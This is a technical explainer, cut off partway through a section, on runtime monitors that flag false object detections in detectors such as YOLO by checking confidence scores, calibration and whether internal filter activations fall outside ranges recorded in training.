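# Detecting false object detections from the internal signals of neural networks

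## What does an object detector compute, and what can be read from inside it?

An object detector is a neural network that takes in an image and outputs boxes around the objects in it, each with a class name such as "car" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Driver assistance systems, robots and surveillance cameras use detectors, and engineers are testing them for locating the runway when an aircraft lands. A common mistake is the false detection, a reported box that matches no real object of the reported class. The box may contain only a shadow, or a truck labelled "car".

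In testing, engineers find false detections by comparing the detector's boxes with boxes that people drew by hand, but there are no hand-drawn boxes to compare with once the detector is running in a car. Researchers have therefore built monitors, which watch a running detector and raise an alarm when an output looks wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that work from the incoming image, the final output, or the values the network computes in between.

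Those internal values are attractive because the network already computes them and because they far outnumber the scores in the output. But nobody knows in advance what they should be. A safety engineer can write a rule that a car must keep two seconds behind the next one, but not a meaningful rule about the 212th filter of the 40th layer. Monitors of this kind therefore have to learn from examples which internal values usually accompany correct answers. Dario and colleagues note that researchers designed most of these monitors for image classification, where the network gives the whole picture one label, and very few for object detection.

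### One image through a YOLO detector

YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a family of detectors that began with *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2016). Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), who work for the company behind several recent versions, say in *Ultralytics YOLO26* that it is still the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry. The fourth version is a good example because its parts are easy to tell apart. *YOLOv4* (Bochkovskiy, Wang and Liao, 2020) divides a detector into a backbone, a neck and a head. The backbone is a long stack of layers that turns pixels into coarser and coarser grids of features. The neck merges grids from several depths of the backbone, and the head turns the merged grids into boxes and class names.

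Suppose the image is 416 × 416 pixels. Five layers of the backbone each halve the width and height, so the last grid has 13 × 13 cells, one for every 32 × 32 pixels. Redmon and Farhadi (2017) chose an odd number in *YOLO9000* to get a single cell in the middle, where large objects tend to be. The neck also uses finer grids, with 26 × 26 cells for medium objects and 52 × 52 for small ones.

Each cell of each grid has three anchor boxes, which are template shapes (a tall one for a standing person, say). For every template the head outputs a candidate box. Limberg, Melnik and colleagues (2023), in *YOLO*, did the count:

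3 × (13² + 26² + 52²) = 3 × 3,549 = 10,647 candidates

A detector trained on COCO, a standard dataset with 80 classes, outputs 85 numbers for each candidate. The total is 904,995 numbers, more than the 519,168 colour values in the input image.

Four of the 85 numbers set the box's position and size. In *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018), whose head design YOLOv4 keeps, two of them shift the box's centre within its cell and two resize the template. The fifth number is the objectness, a score for whether the box contains any object. The other 80 are class scores, one per class.

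Objectness has measured different things in different versions of YOLO. In the original, the training target was the probability of an object multiplied by how well the box fits it. In the third version, the target is 1 for the template that overlaps a real object best and 0 for most others. For monitoring, it matters that training corrects the class scores only where there is an object. Over an empty patch of road they have no trained meaning, and a "car" score of 0.95 is possible. The detector has to rely on low objectness to reject such a box. In the original design, it multiplies the two scores, so an objectness of 0.9 and a car score of 0.8 give a confidence of 0.72. An objectness of 0.05 and a car score of 0.95 give about 0.05, and a threshold removes the box.

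Nearly all of the 10,647 candidates are removed this way. Limberg and colleagues found that at most four cells, and usually only one or two, respond to one object with high confidence. These cells predict similar boxes, and non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. Bochkovskiy and colleagues point out that the procedure does not use the image features directly. It uses only scores and coordinates, so if it compares boxes of all classes together, a box with the wrong class and a score of 0.8 will delete a box with the right class and a score of 0.7 on the same object.

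Newer YOLO versions have dropped some of this. The default head of YOLO26 outputs at most 300 detections and needs no non-maximum suppression. An optional second head, which Jocher and colleagues keep for slightly higher accuracy, still covers 8,400 positions but outputs only four box values and one score per class for each position. It has no separate objectness score, so a monitor that compares objectness with the class score would need a redesign.

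Two other designs come up often in research on monitors. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) splits detection into two stages. A small network first proposes regions and gives each an objectness score, and a second network then classifies each region using the features under it. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) removed both proposals and anchor boxes. Its detector has a fixed number of learned vectors, called object queries. Each query draws on the whole image and yields either one box or the answer "no object". Training pairs every real object with exactly one query, which discourages duplicate boxes. A box from such a detector doesn't belong to a grid cell, so a monitor has to read the box's internal values from its query.

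### Which boxes count as correct

To decide whether a reported box is right, evaluators measure its overlap with the boxes that people drew. The measure is intersection over union, or IoU:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{\text{area of } A\cap B}{\text{area of } A\cup B}$$

If one box of 100 × 100 pixels lies 20 pixels to the right of another, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.67. If the offset is 40 pixels, the IoU falls to 6,000/14,000, or 0.43.

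A common rule asks for an IoU of at least 0.5. The evaluator goes through the reported boxes from the highest score down and pairs each with a true object of the same class that it overlaps enough, using every true object only once. A paired box is a correct detection and an unpaired one is a false detection. A true object that nothing pairs with is a miss. Here is how that works out for an imaginary street scene with two cars and a pedestrian:

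| Reported box | Best overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| car, score 0.92 | first car, IoU 0.81 | correct |
| car, score 0.75 | first car, IoU 0.62 | false: that car already has its box |
| car, score 0.66 | pedestrian, IoU 0.70 | false: wrong class |
| car, score 0.58 | nothing above 0.1 | false: only background |

The second car and the pedestrian are misses. A monitor that judges reported boxes can't detect that the second car was missed, because it has no box. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021), a study of confident detector errors, uses the same 0.5 threshold to separate boxes on nothing from boxes on a mislabeled object.

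The IoU threshold that separates correct detections from false ones is a convention. Redmon and Farhadi cite a finding that people have trouble telling an IoU of 0.3 from one of 0.5 by eye, and the COCO benchmark averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Under the usual threshold of 0.5, a correctly named car at an IoU of 0.48 counts as a false detection, and a monitor that doesn't flag it is scored as missing an error. Every measure of a monitor's performance therefore depends on the chosen threshold.

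### From feature maps to values a monitor can use

The backbone, neck and most heads consist of convolutional layers. Each layer turns one stack of number grids into another using filters, which are small blocks of learned weights that often span 3 × 3 cells and run through the whole depth of the incoming stack. At each position, the network multiplies the filter's weights by the numbers beneath them, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function to get one activation. In the original YOLO, this function leaves positive sums unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.1. Moving the filter over the whole grid produces a grid of activations called a feature map, or channel.

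The backbone of the third YOLO version has 17,856 filters across its 52 convolutional layers, with 32 in the first layer and 1,024 in the last. For a 416 × 416 pixel image, the last layer alone produces 13 × 13 × 1,024 = 173,056 activations. A monitor that has to keep pace with video needs to reduce these activations to a smaller set of numbers.

The usual first step is to reduce each feature map to a single number, a filter-wise value. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020), in *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, use three: the mean of the map, its maximum and its standard deviation. These can disagree badly. Take two tiny maps, written row by row:

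| Feature map | Mean | Maximum | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0; 0, 4] | 1 | 4 | 1.73 |
| [1, 1; 1, 1] | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A filter that responds strongly in one spot can have the same mean activation as one that responds weakly everywhere, so a monitor that stores only the mean cannot distinguish them. Their maximum activations differ, but a single noisy cell is enough to change a maximum.

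A layer-wise value summarizes a whole layer. It can be an average over the filters, but it is more informative to measure how well the layer's activations fit the class that the detector reported. Suppose a layer has two filters, and over the training images their maxima average (4, 1) for cars and (1, 3) for trucks. The detector reports a car, and the maxima are (1.5, 2.5). That point is 2.9 units from the car average and 0.7 from the truck average, so the layer's activations fit "truck" better. Real methods use hundreds of filters per layer and replace the plain distance with a density estimate or a small trained classifier.

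The values described so far cover a whole image, but a false detection is a single box, so the monitor cuts the patch matching that box out of each feature map. A box from pixel 96 to 224 across and from 64 to 256 down covers 4 × 6 cells of the 13 × 13 grid and 16 × 24 cells of the 52 × 52 grid. Patches of different sizes are hard to compare. RoIAlign, from *Mask R-CNN* (2017), makes them the same size by dividing each patch into a fixed number of bins, interpolating values at a few points in each bin, and taking their average or maximum. *SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) reduces each patch to one value per channel at four layers of the backbone, then joins the results into one long vector per detected object.

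Cutting out the patch does not isolate the object, because an activation deep in the network depends on a wide area of the image, called its receptive field. For the backbone of the fourth YOLO version, Bochkovskiy and colleagues give a receptive field of 725 × 725 pixels with an input of only 512 × 512. In principle, a cell in the middle of the last grid can therefore depend on the whole image, and even a cell at the edge can depend on more than two thirds of the image's width. In practice, the influence is more local. Limberg and colleagues traced which parts of an intermediate layer drive a given output and found them concentrated around the corresponding cell. Small objects are still a problem. A pedestrian 20 pixels wide doesn't fill even one cell of the coarsest grid, so the cell's activations will also reflect much of the background.

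A raw activation is informative only when compared with the values that the same filter produced on other images, for example the range it covered in training. Unlike a probability, it has no upper limit and can be negative, and its scale is an arbitrary result of training. Many networks also rescale the values in each channel by learned amounts (batch normalisation), so an activation of 4 may be very large for one filter and ordinary for another. A high activation therefore does not by itself show that the network is confident.

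Papers often refer to the "confidence" of a layer or a filter, but the term has no standard definition in that use. For classifiers it most often means the softmax score, which is the network's outputs rescaled to add up to 1. *RAT* (2025) uses the robust radius, roughly the size of the smallest change to the input that would change the network's answer. *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2021) computes confidence from the classes predicted at individual layers and treats values below 0.5 as low. A 0.7 under one definition is therefore not comparable to a 0.7 under another. The detector's own score is not a true probability either. *Confidence Calibration for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2022) reports that modern detectors tend to be miscalibrated, meaning that among boxes scored 0.8, for example, the share that are correct is often not 80%.

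### How to score a monitor

Every monitor gives each detection a number for how suspect it is. The most common measure of the quality of these numbers is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher number than a randomly chosen correct output. Suppose three false detections get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four correct ones get 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The false detection has the higher number in 11 of the 12 possible pairs of a false and a correct detection, all except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

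Wilson and colleagues consider a second measure, FPR95, the better guide to deployment because a running system needs a threshold as well as a ranking. It applies to monitors that should reject out-of-distribution detections, those unlike the training data, such as a box around an animal of a kind the detector never trained on. The evaluator sets the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of the in-distribution detections, then measures the share of out-of-distribution detections it also accepts, which should be low. With 200 in-distribution detections and 50 out-of-distribution ones, the monitor accepts 190 of the in-distribution detections. If it also accepts 10 of the out-of-distribution ones, the FPR95 is 10/50, or 20%.

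Even with an FPR95 of 20%, many alarms can be false. If a car's detector makes 1,000 correct detections of familiar objects for every 10 detections of unfamiliar ones, that threshold yields about 50 false alarms and 8 justified ones. FPR95 is also a poor measure of ordinary mistakes, because a detector can fail on images that resemble its training data and succeed on images that don't. Dario and colleagues therefore treat unfamiliar input as only a rough proxy for error.

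On real images, whether the mean or the maximum works better can depend on the datasets. Rahman and colleagues trained monitors to flag whole images on which a Faster R-CNN detector did badly, using the last convolutional layer of its backbone. With detector and monitor trained on the driving dataset KITTI and tested on another, BDD, filter means gave an AUROC of 0.831 and filter maxima only 0.605. When they swapped the datasets, the maxima did slightly better, 0.682 to 0.665. Using mean, maximum and standard deviation together gave the best result in all four tests on an unfamiliar dataset. In one of these tests, with a larger backbone, that best result was 0.587, not much better than chance.

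## Which false detections does the final confidence score let through?

The confidence threshold already acts as a simple monitor by removing most boxes on empty road or sky. A monitor that uses the network's internal signals is useful only if it catches false detections that pass this threshold.

### Sorting the errors

Researchers sort false detections by how much the box overlaps a real object and whether it names that object's class. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, published a toolbox for this with two overlap thresholds. A box counts as well placed at an IoU of 0.5 or more, and as lying on background at 0.1 or less. Pato, Negrinho and Aguiar (2019), in *Seeing without Looking*, used the same two thresholds but grouped the boxes differently:

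| Error | Rule in TIDE | Rule of Pato and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Background error | IoU of at most 0.1 with every real object | IoU below 0.1 |
| Class confusion | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of another class | IoU of at least 0.1 with an object of another class |
| Poor localisation | right class, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | the same |
| Wrong class and poor localisation | another class, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | part of class confusion |
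| Duplicate | right class and good overlap, but a higher-scoring box already has the object | part of poor localisation |

A "car" box that overlaps a truck with an IoU of 0.3 therefore counts as a class confusion under Pato and colleagues' rules but not under TIDE's, so error shares measured under the two sets of rules are not comparable. Pato and colleagues also separate confusions between similar classes from those between dissimilar ones. They treat classes as similar if COCO puts them in the same broad group, as it does with cars and trucks but not with cars and pedestrians.

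Background errors include detections of real objects that the dataset does not label. COCO has no class for moths, so its annotators did not draw boxes around them. If a detector reports a moth as an umbrella, TIDE counts this as a background error.

### What each error costs

Simply counting errors would give a faint box with a score of 0.05 the same weight as one with 0.95. TIDE therefore measures the effect of each error type on average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is high when a detector finds most objects and ranks its correct boxes above its false ones. The program repairs all errors of one type, leaves the others alone and recomputes the score. For Mask R-CNN on COCO, which starts at 61.7, Bolya and colleagues found these gains:

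| Repaired error | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Missed objects | 7.0 |
| Poor localisation | 6.2 |
| Background errors | 4.1 |
| Class confusion | 3.3 |
| Wrong class and poor localisation | 1.2 |
| Duplicates | 0.2 |

These figures depend heavily on the required overlap. When Bolya and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 0.9, poor localisation accounted for a loss of 55.1 points and class confusion for a loss of only 0.2.

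Background errors still lower the accuracy of newer detectors considerably. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) reports that, in a YOLOv10-based detector tested on drone photographs, background errors lowered accuracy by 6.4 points and missed objects lowered it by 10.2. Nizar et al. (2026), in *CoRef-DETR*, studied a network that outlines objects in underwater images. Background errors lowered its accuracy by 5.0 to 5.9 points in four of five test settings. The network mostly confused classes that look alike. On one dataset, 64.5% of its class confusions were among reefs, aquatic plants and sea floor.

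Pato and colleagues measured how much accuracy a detector loses because of its scores alone. They kept every box and class from a strong detector, Cascade R-CNN, and replaced only the scores, giving each matched box its true overlap with the object and every false detection a zero. Average precision on COCO rose from 42.1 to 55.8. No real system can do this, because it requires the right answers, but it shows that better scores alone could add nearly 14 points. They also added up the confidence that Cascade R-CNN and Faster R-CNN gave to all their boxes, and found that most of it went to false detections.

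Some of these "errors" are labelling mistakes. Bolya and colleagues traced 50 of Mask R-CNN's 100 most confident background errors to bad labels, such as unlabelled doughnuts. They also traced 30 of its 100 most confident localisation errors to bad labels. Theodoridis, Schilling and Maucher (2026), in *Differences in Detection*, note that the usual COCO test images have about 37,000 labels, while two later relabelling efforts produced 41,000 and 47,000. If a monitor correctly accepts a box around an unlabelled car, the evaluation counts it as a missed error.

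### Confident errors in ordinary photographs

*TIDE* covers boxes at every score, while *Natural Adversarial Objects* concentrates on the worst case, errors with high confidence scores. The researchers ran EfficientDet-D7, a detector trained on COCO, on about 1.9 million photographs with labels for 600 classes. Roughly 2% of the photographs (43,860) had at least one box that scored above 0.8 but matched either no labelled object or an object of another class.

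Many of these were not real errors, because the collection's labels are incomplete. A photograph of a horse and a pig may have a box only for the horse, and a correct "pig" would then look false. Five people therefore checked each image to confirm that the detector was wrong and that the object was easy to recognise, which excluded drawings and blurry or partly hidden objects. Only 7,934 images, or 18.1%, passed. In these, the detector reported, for example, a shark as an aeroplane, a coin as a clock and a rhinoceros as an elephant.

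The researchers then labelled these images with the COCO classes and tested seven detectors on them. The table shows average precision for five of the detectors. The YOLO figure for COCO comes from a different set of test images. The last column excludes boxes on objects outside the 80 COCO classes.

| Detector | COCO | New images | New images, known classes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 21.2 | 13.5 | 22.8 |
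| YOLO, third version | 33.0 | 10.0 | 17.5 |
| Mask R-CNN | 37.9 | 15.2 | 24.6 |
| EfficientDet-D4 | 49.3 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| EfficientDet-D7 | 53.4 | 13.6 | 26.6 |

EfficientDet-D7, the best detector on COCO, lost three quarters of its score on these images and ranked below two weaker detectors. The comparison is a little unfair to it, since the researchers picked the images because it had failed on them. Faster R-CNN did slightly better on the known classes than on COCO. But most of the other detectors lost more than half their score even though they weren't used to select the images, so different designs evidently share many of the same confident errors.

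Two further experiments suggest why. The researchers swapped random patches inside each box until the object's shape was barely recognisable, and the detector's confidence usually fell only modestly. They also cut objects out and placed them on new backgrounds, such as a forest or a beach, and the confidence again changed little. The detectors seem to rely on local texture and small parts. For example, a shark's fin looks like an aeroplane's tail, and the surrounding water does little to lower the confidence score.

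### Two cases from the road

The best-known official account of changing classifications is the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report on a crash in Tempe, Arizona. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the report, the car's automated driving system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", but never as a pedestrian. Whenever the class changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path.

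These classifications came from radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), so the crash is not evidence about the scores of camera-based detectors. The board named the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because of distraction by a phone, not misclassification. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. The case does illustrate that a system can detect an object in good time and still act wrongly because it has the wrong class.

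Background errors create the opposite danger, because they can make a car brake when nothing is in its way. In February 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into about 416,000 Tesla cars after 354 complaints of unexpected braking. In April 2024 it upgraded a similar inquiry into Honda cars to an engineering analysis, which is a more detailed stage. The agency did not attribute the braking to false detections in either announcement, and a driver's complaint is not enough to determine whether the camera, another sensor or the control software was responsible.

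### Why a wrong box can get a high score

A common explanation starts with softmax, which turns the raw class scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1}+\dots+e^{z_K}}$$

The probabilities have to add up to 1, so they depend only on the differences between the raw scores. If a network with three classes gives an image the raw scores 5, 2 and 2, the top class receives a probability of 0.91. An image with the scores −2, −5 and −5 fits every class much worse, but its top class also receives 0.91 because the differences are the same. The network can therefore label a moth as an umbrella with high confidence, even if the moth looks only slightly more like an umbrella than like anything else.

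A detector such as Faster R-CNN can reject a region by classifying it as "background", but it learns what background looks like from its training images. *Natural Adversarial Objects* points out that COCO contains few underwater photographs because "fish" is not one of its classes, so a detector trained on it has few examples from which to learn to reject sharks.

Softmax also cannot fully explain these confident errors. Recent YOLO versions and EfficientDet score each class separately, so they can give a moth a low score for all 80 classes. Yet EfficientDet-D7 produced the errors in the collection above.

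A deeper reason is that a detector has to extrapolate. To be useful, it must recognise cars that differ from every car in its training images, so training favours weights that apply the label "car" well beyond those examples. Ordinary training doesn't limit how far beyond. The raw scores can also keep growing as an input moves further from familiar ones. With raw scores of 3, 0 and 0, the top class gets a confidence of 0.91. If an unusual image doubles the scores to 6, 0 and 0, the confidence rises to 0.995, even though the image may not resemble any training example.

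In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits. The network classified the noise as digits with an average confidence of 91%.

### Calibration

To measure how badly a detector is calibrated, evaluators sort its boxes into bins by score. In each bin $b$ they compare the average score $\bar s_b$ with the share of correct boxes $\pi_b$, and then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share $w_b$ of all boxes:

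$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_b w_b\,|\bar s_b-\pi_b|$$

For example, 100 boxes might be split into two bins. The first bin has 60 boxes with an average score of 0.9, and 48 of them (80%) are correct, so the gap between average score and accuracy is 0.1. The second has 40 boxes with an average score of 0.5, and 18 of them (45%) are correct, so the gap is 0.05. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the boxes gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

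The simplest remedy is to recalibrate the scores after training. Isotonic regression, for example, uses labelled images to fit a non-decreasing curve that maps each score to the share of boxes that were correct. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) reports that Kuzucu and colleagues found this step gave a calibration error on COCO more than 7 percentage points lower than that of a detector specially trained for calibration.

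The curve is fitted to familiar data, though, and it doesn't carry over well. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, tested two detectors that draw three-dimensional boxes around road users, one working from cameras and one from lidar. They recalibrated each class separately on normal driving data, then corrupted the test data in ten ways, for example with simulated snow:

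| Detector and test data | Calibration error, raw | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, normal | 0.086 | 0.030 |
| Cameras, corrupted | 0.130 | 0.074 |
| Lidar, normal | 0.155 | 0.019 |
| Lidar, corrupted | 0.225 | 0.071 |

Recalibration still helped on corrupted data, but the remaining error was more than twice as large for cameras and almost four times as large for lidar. Beemelmanns and colleagues then made the correction depend on an internal signal, which was how closely the detector's object query resembled the queries that produced correct detections in training. On corrupted data this lowered the error only slightly, from 0.074 to 0.072 for cameras. The error fell more, from 0.051 to 0.036, when they calibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore.

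A change of dataset can similarly worsen a YOLO detector's calibration. In *Ev-YOLO*, Barbarit--Gaboriau, Laghmara and colleagues (2026) trained a small YOLOv8 model on the driving dataset KITTI. Its calibration error was 0.034 on other KITTI images, 0.154 on a dataset with bad weather and 0.188 on a third dataset. They also built a variant that estimates how much evidence it has for each answer, and its calibration error stayed below 0.01 on all three. But the variant still detected objects poorly in bad weather, where its average precision was only 6.7, against 86.3 on KITTI. Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues attribute part of its low calibration error to a general tendency towards low scores.

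Even with perfect calibration, one in ten boxes scored 0.9 is wrong, and the score can't be used to tell which. Recalibrating all scores with a single rising curve also keeps the boxes in the same order, apart from ties. A false detection that outranked a correct one still won't rank below it, so the AUROC hardly changes.

### The score as a benchmark

How well the score ranks errors is a separate matter from how accurate its values are, and here it does much better. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest possible monitor for a classifier: take the largest softmax probability and treat a low value as suspect. They tried it on handwritten digits and on two sets of small colour photographs, with 10 and 100 classes:

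| Test images | Average confidence when wrong | AUROC for finding errors |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 86% | 0.97 |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 80% | 0.93 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 66% | 0.87 |

The digit classifier was 86% confident on average when it was wrong, so its confidence can't be read as the probability that it is right. But it was usually even more confident when it was right, so the score was excellent at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones. The score also separated random noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90, even though the classifier was 91% confident on the noise.

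This maximum-softmax baseline needs no extra training or computation, and an internal monitor is useful only if it beats this baseline. The equivalent for detectors is the box's confidence score. Pato and colleagues trained a second network to rescore boxes from their scores, classes and positions, and measured how much the original scores contributed. With all three inputs, rescoring raised the average precision of Cascade R-CNN from 42.1 to 42.8. Without the original scores, rescoring lowered it to 39.9.

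Detectors also output useful numbers other than the class score. For each edge of a box, YOLOv8 spreads probability over 16 possible distances instead of predicting a single position. Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues used the width of this spread as a warning sign of false detections. On KITTI, it separated correct from false detections with an AUROC of 0.79 in the standard model and 0.94 in their variant. A fair test of internal signals should compare them with such outputs as well as the class score.

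Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026), in *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*, trained two estimators to predict which type of error, if any, each box of a YOLO detector contained. One used only the detector's outputs and the size and position of the box, while the other also used internal features. Averaged over error types, the estimator with internal features did better in 15 of 16 conditions, which varied the dataset, the random seeds and the amount of training data.

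Internal features improved the detection of background errors, duplicates and poor localisation in all 16 conditions, but improved the detection of class confusion in only 2. A shortage of class confusions to learn from may be part of the reason, since Nakaya and colleagues had only 1,125 labelled images for training and tuning the estimators.

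## Can the values of single filters reveal a false detection?

The estimators that Nakaya and colleagues trained needed labelled examples of every kind of error. An approach that doesn't need these examples takes a value from each filter separately and treats a prediction as suspect when too many of these values look wrong.

### Confidence from a single channel

*Reducing False-Positive Detections Using the Distance Between Activation Distributions in Individual Channels* (2022) applies this idea to a network that outlines possible lung cancer nodules in three-dimensional CT scans. In each channel of a deep layer, the method compares the activations inside the predicted outline with those in the area around it. The statistical distance between the two groups is that channel's confidence, and combining the distances over all channels gives one confidence for the layer. Here is an invented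 example with three channels, using the difference between average activations as a simple distance:

| Channel | Real nodule: inside, around | Distance | Noise: inside, around | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 1 | 4 | 1.5, 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 3, 0 | 3 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| C | 2, 2 | 0 | 2.1, 2 | 0.1 |
| Layer (mean) | | 2.3 | | 0.2 |

Channel C is useless here, but the other two channels compensate. On the CT scans, the method gave higher precision (the share of reported detections that are real) than a threshold on the network's output.

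The method relies on real objects standing out from their surroundings, so it helps against background errors, at least when the background is fairly uniform. It can't detect class confusion, because a truck labelled "car" stands out from the road as clearly as a car does.

The Bosch patent *Method for determining a confidence value of an object of a class* (Abrecht and Willers, 2022) combines a layer's feature maps into an activation signature for the reported class, which is a region of the image where the layer responds to that class. It then enlarges the signature to the size of the image and uses the fraction that lies inside the detector's box as the confidence. If the signature for "car" covers 5,000 pixels and 4,000 of them are in the box, the confidence is 0.8. A weakness of this formula is that a box around the entire image would always get a confidence of 1.

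### Recording normal ranges

Neither method checks whether an activation is unusual for a car. A monitor needs a record of what the same part of the network produced for earlier cars to check this. Engineers make the record by running the trained network over its training images again and saving the activations for each class. During use, the monitor compares new activations with the record for the class the network predicts. Most such monitors keep a record for every unit (one position in one feature map), but the same procedures work with one value per filter.

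*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2019) proposed the coarsest record, which contains only whether each unit was on (above zero) or off. With four units, a training image might give the pattern 1101. The monitor stores the patterns of correctly classified training images and raises an alarm if a new pattern differs from every stored one in more than a set number of places. This assumes that the combination of active units characterises a class and that the strength of their activity matters little.

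In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2020) kept the strength of each unit's activation, recording its lowest and highest values across the training images. The resulting intervals form a box in a space with one dimension per unit, and an input is suspect if its values fall outside the box. However, values that are each within their interval can still form an abnormal combination. For example, one filter may be high only for cars seen from the front and another only for cars seen from behind. An image that makes both high is unlike any training image, yet it falls inside the box. To reduce this problem, Henzinger and colleagues grouped similar training images and drew a smaller box around each group.

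Rossolini, Biondi and Buttazzo (2021), in *Increasing the Confidence of Deep Neural Networks by Coverage Analysis*, also use the minimum and maximum for each class, but they tolerate some outliers. They build the record, which they call a signature, only from training images that the network classified correctly with a softmax score above 0.9. For a new image they count the number η of units outside their intervals and turn it into a confidence:

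$$c = e^{-\eta \ln 2/\tau} = 2^{-\eta/\tau}$$

The confidence starts at 1 and halves for every τ units out of range. In their example, τ is 10 and the network reads handwritten digits. An ordinary 8 with a softmax score of 0.974 had 2 units out of range, so its confidence was 0.87. A slightly altered digit that the network misread as a 6 had a similar softmax score, 0.918, but 63 units were out of range, so its confidence was only 0.013.

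In a finer version, Rossolini and colleagues divide each interval into 16 or 32 equal parts and store the share of training images whose value fell into each. A value in a part that held 30% of the images adds 0.7 to η, and a value in an empty part adds 1. Even typical values add to η, so τ has to be much larger.

The last kind of record has a mean and a standard deviation for each unit. A value counts as normal if it lies within about two standard deviations of the mean. If the values follow a bell curve, this range holds 95% of them. *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks* (Hashemi, Křetínskỳ and colleagues, 2022) bases its monitor on such ranges.

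The records can disagree about the same value. Suppose a filter gave the values 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 9 for ten training images of cars:

| Record | What it contains | New value 6.5 | New value 8.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On or off | always on | normal | normal |
| Minimum and maximum | 2 to 9 | normal | normal |
| Seven equal parts | shares of 0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0, 0 and 0.1 | adds 1 to η | adds 0.9 to η |
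| Mean ± 2 standard deviations | −0.4 to 7.4 | normal | unusual |

The single 9 widens the interval so much that neither new value looks unusual. More training data makes this worse, since an interval between the smallest and largest values can only grow. Only the division into parts shows that no earlier value was near 6.5.

The simple interval worked well, at least on easy images. Rossolini and colleagues tested their monitors on two small classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for pictures of clothes. For each classifier, they distorted 4,000 images so heavily that it gave a wrong class with a score above 0.99. The minimum–maximum monitor flagged all of them, but it also wrongly flagged 0.9% of the correctly classified digits and 11% of the correctly classified clothes. It needed little more than 1 MB of memory and added 23% to the computing time.

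These false alarm rates are probably lower than they would be in practice. The correct images in the test all had a softmax score above 0.9, so the monitor was never tested on correct predictions with lower scores. Rossolini and colleagues also used examples of deliberate attacks to set the thresholds, whereas engineers often can't know in advance what errors will occur. The networks were also tiny, with two convolutional layers of 20 and 50 filters.

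### From unusual filters to an alarm

If each filter's range holds 95% of its normal values, about 26 filters in a layer of 512 should be out of range even on a normal image. Suppose a new image puts 90 filters out of range, for a score of 90/512, or 0.18. We then have to decide whether that score is high enough for an alarm.

Counts of 90 may be fairly common on good images, because filters don't vary independently. A dark or crowded street can shift hundreds of them at once. If the filters did vary independently, the count would have a standard deviation of about 5, and 90 would be 13 standard deviations above the expected 26.

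Hashemi and colleagues therefore measure how common they are. They set aside calibration images, which are normal images that played no part in computing the ranges, and calculate the same score for each. The new image then gets a p-value:

$$p=\frac{\text{number of calibration images that score at least as high}}{\text{number of calibration images}}$$

If 2 of 100 calibration images score 0.18 or more, the p-value is 0.02, and a monitor with an alarm threshold of 5% raises an alarm. This procedure is a form of conformal anomaly detection. In an earlier monitor for classifiers, Hashemi and other colleagues chose the tolerated number of unusual units by hand.

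The calibration also makes it less important that activations follow a bell curve, which they often don't. For example, the detector that Hashemi and colleagues used has an activation function that divides negative sums by 100 and leaves positive ones unchanged, which squeezes one side of the distribution. The supposed 95% range may therefore hold 92% or 98% of normal values, but the same is true for the calibration images, so the comparison remains fair.

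The threshold is valid only if the calibration images come from the same conditions as the images in use. A monitor calibrated by day may raise alarms constantly at night. A threshold of 5% also means that about one normal image in twenty triggers a false alarm. A camera that takes 20 images per second would then produce about one false alarm per second, unless the system waits for several alarms in a row.

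### The PolyYolo experiment

Hashemi and colleagues tested the method on PolyYolo, a detector based on YOLOv3. They computed the ranges from 500 training images in Cityscapes, the street-scene dataset on which the detector had been trained, and calibrated on 100 other Cityscapes images. With only 20 calibration images, many test images had received the same p-value.

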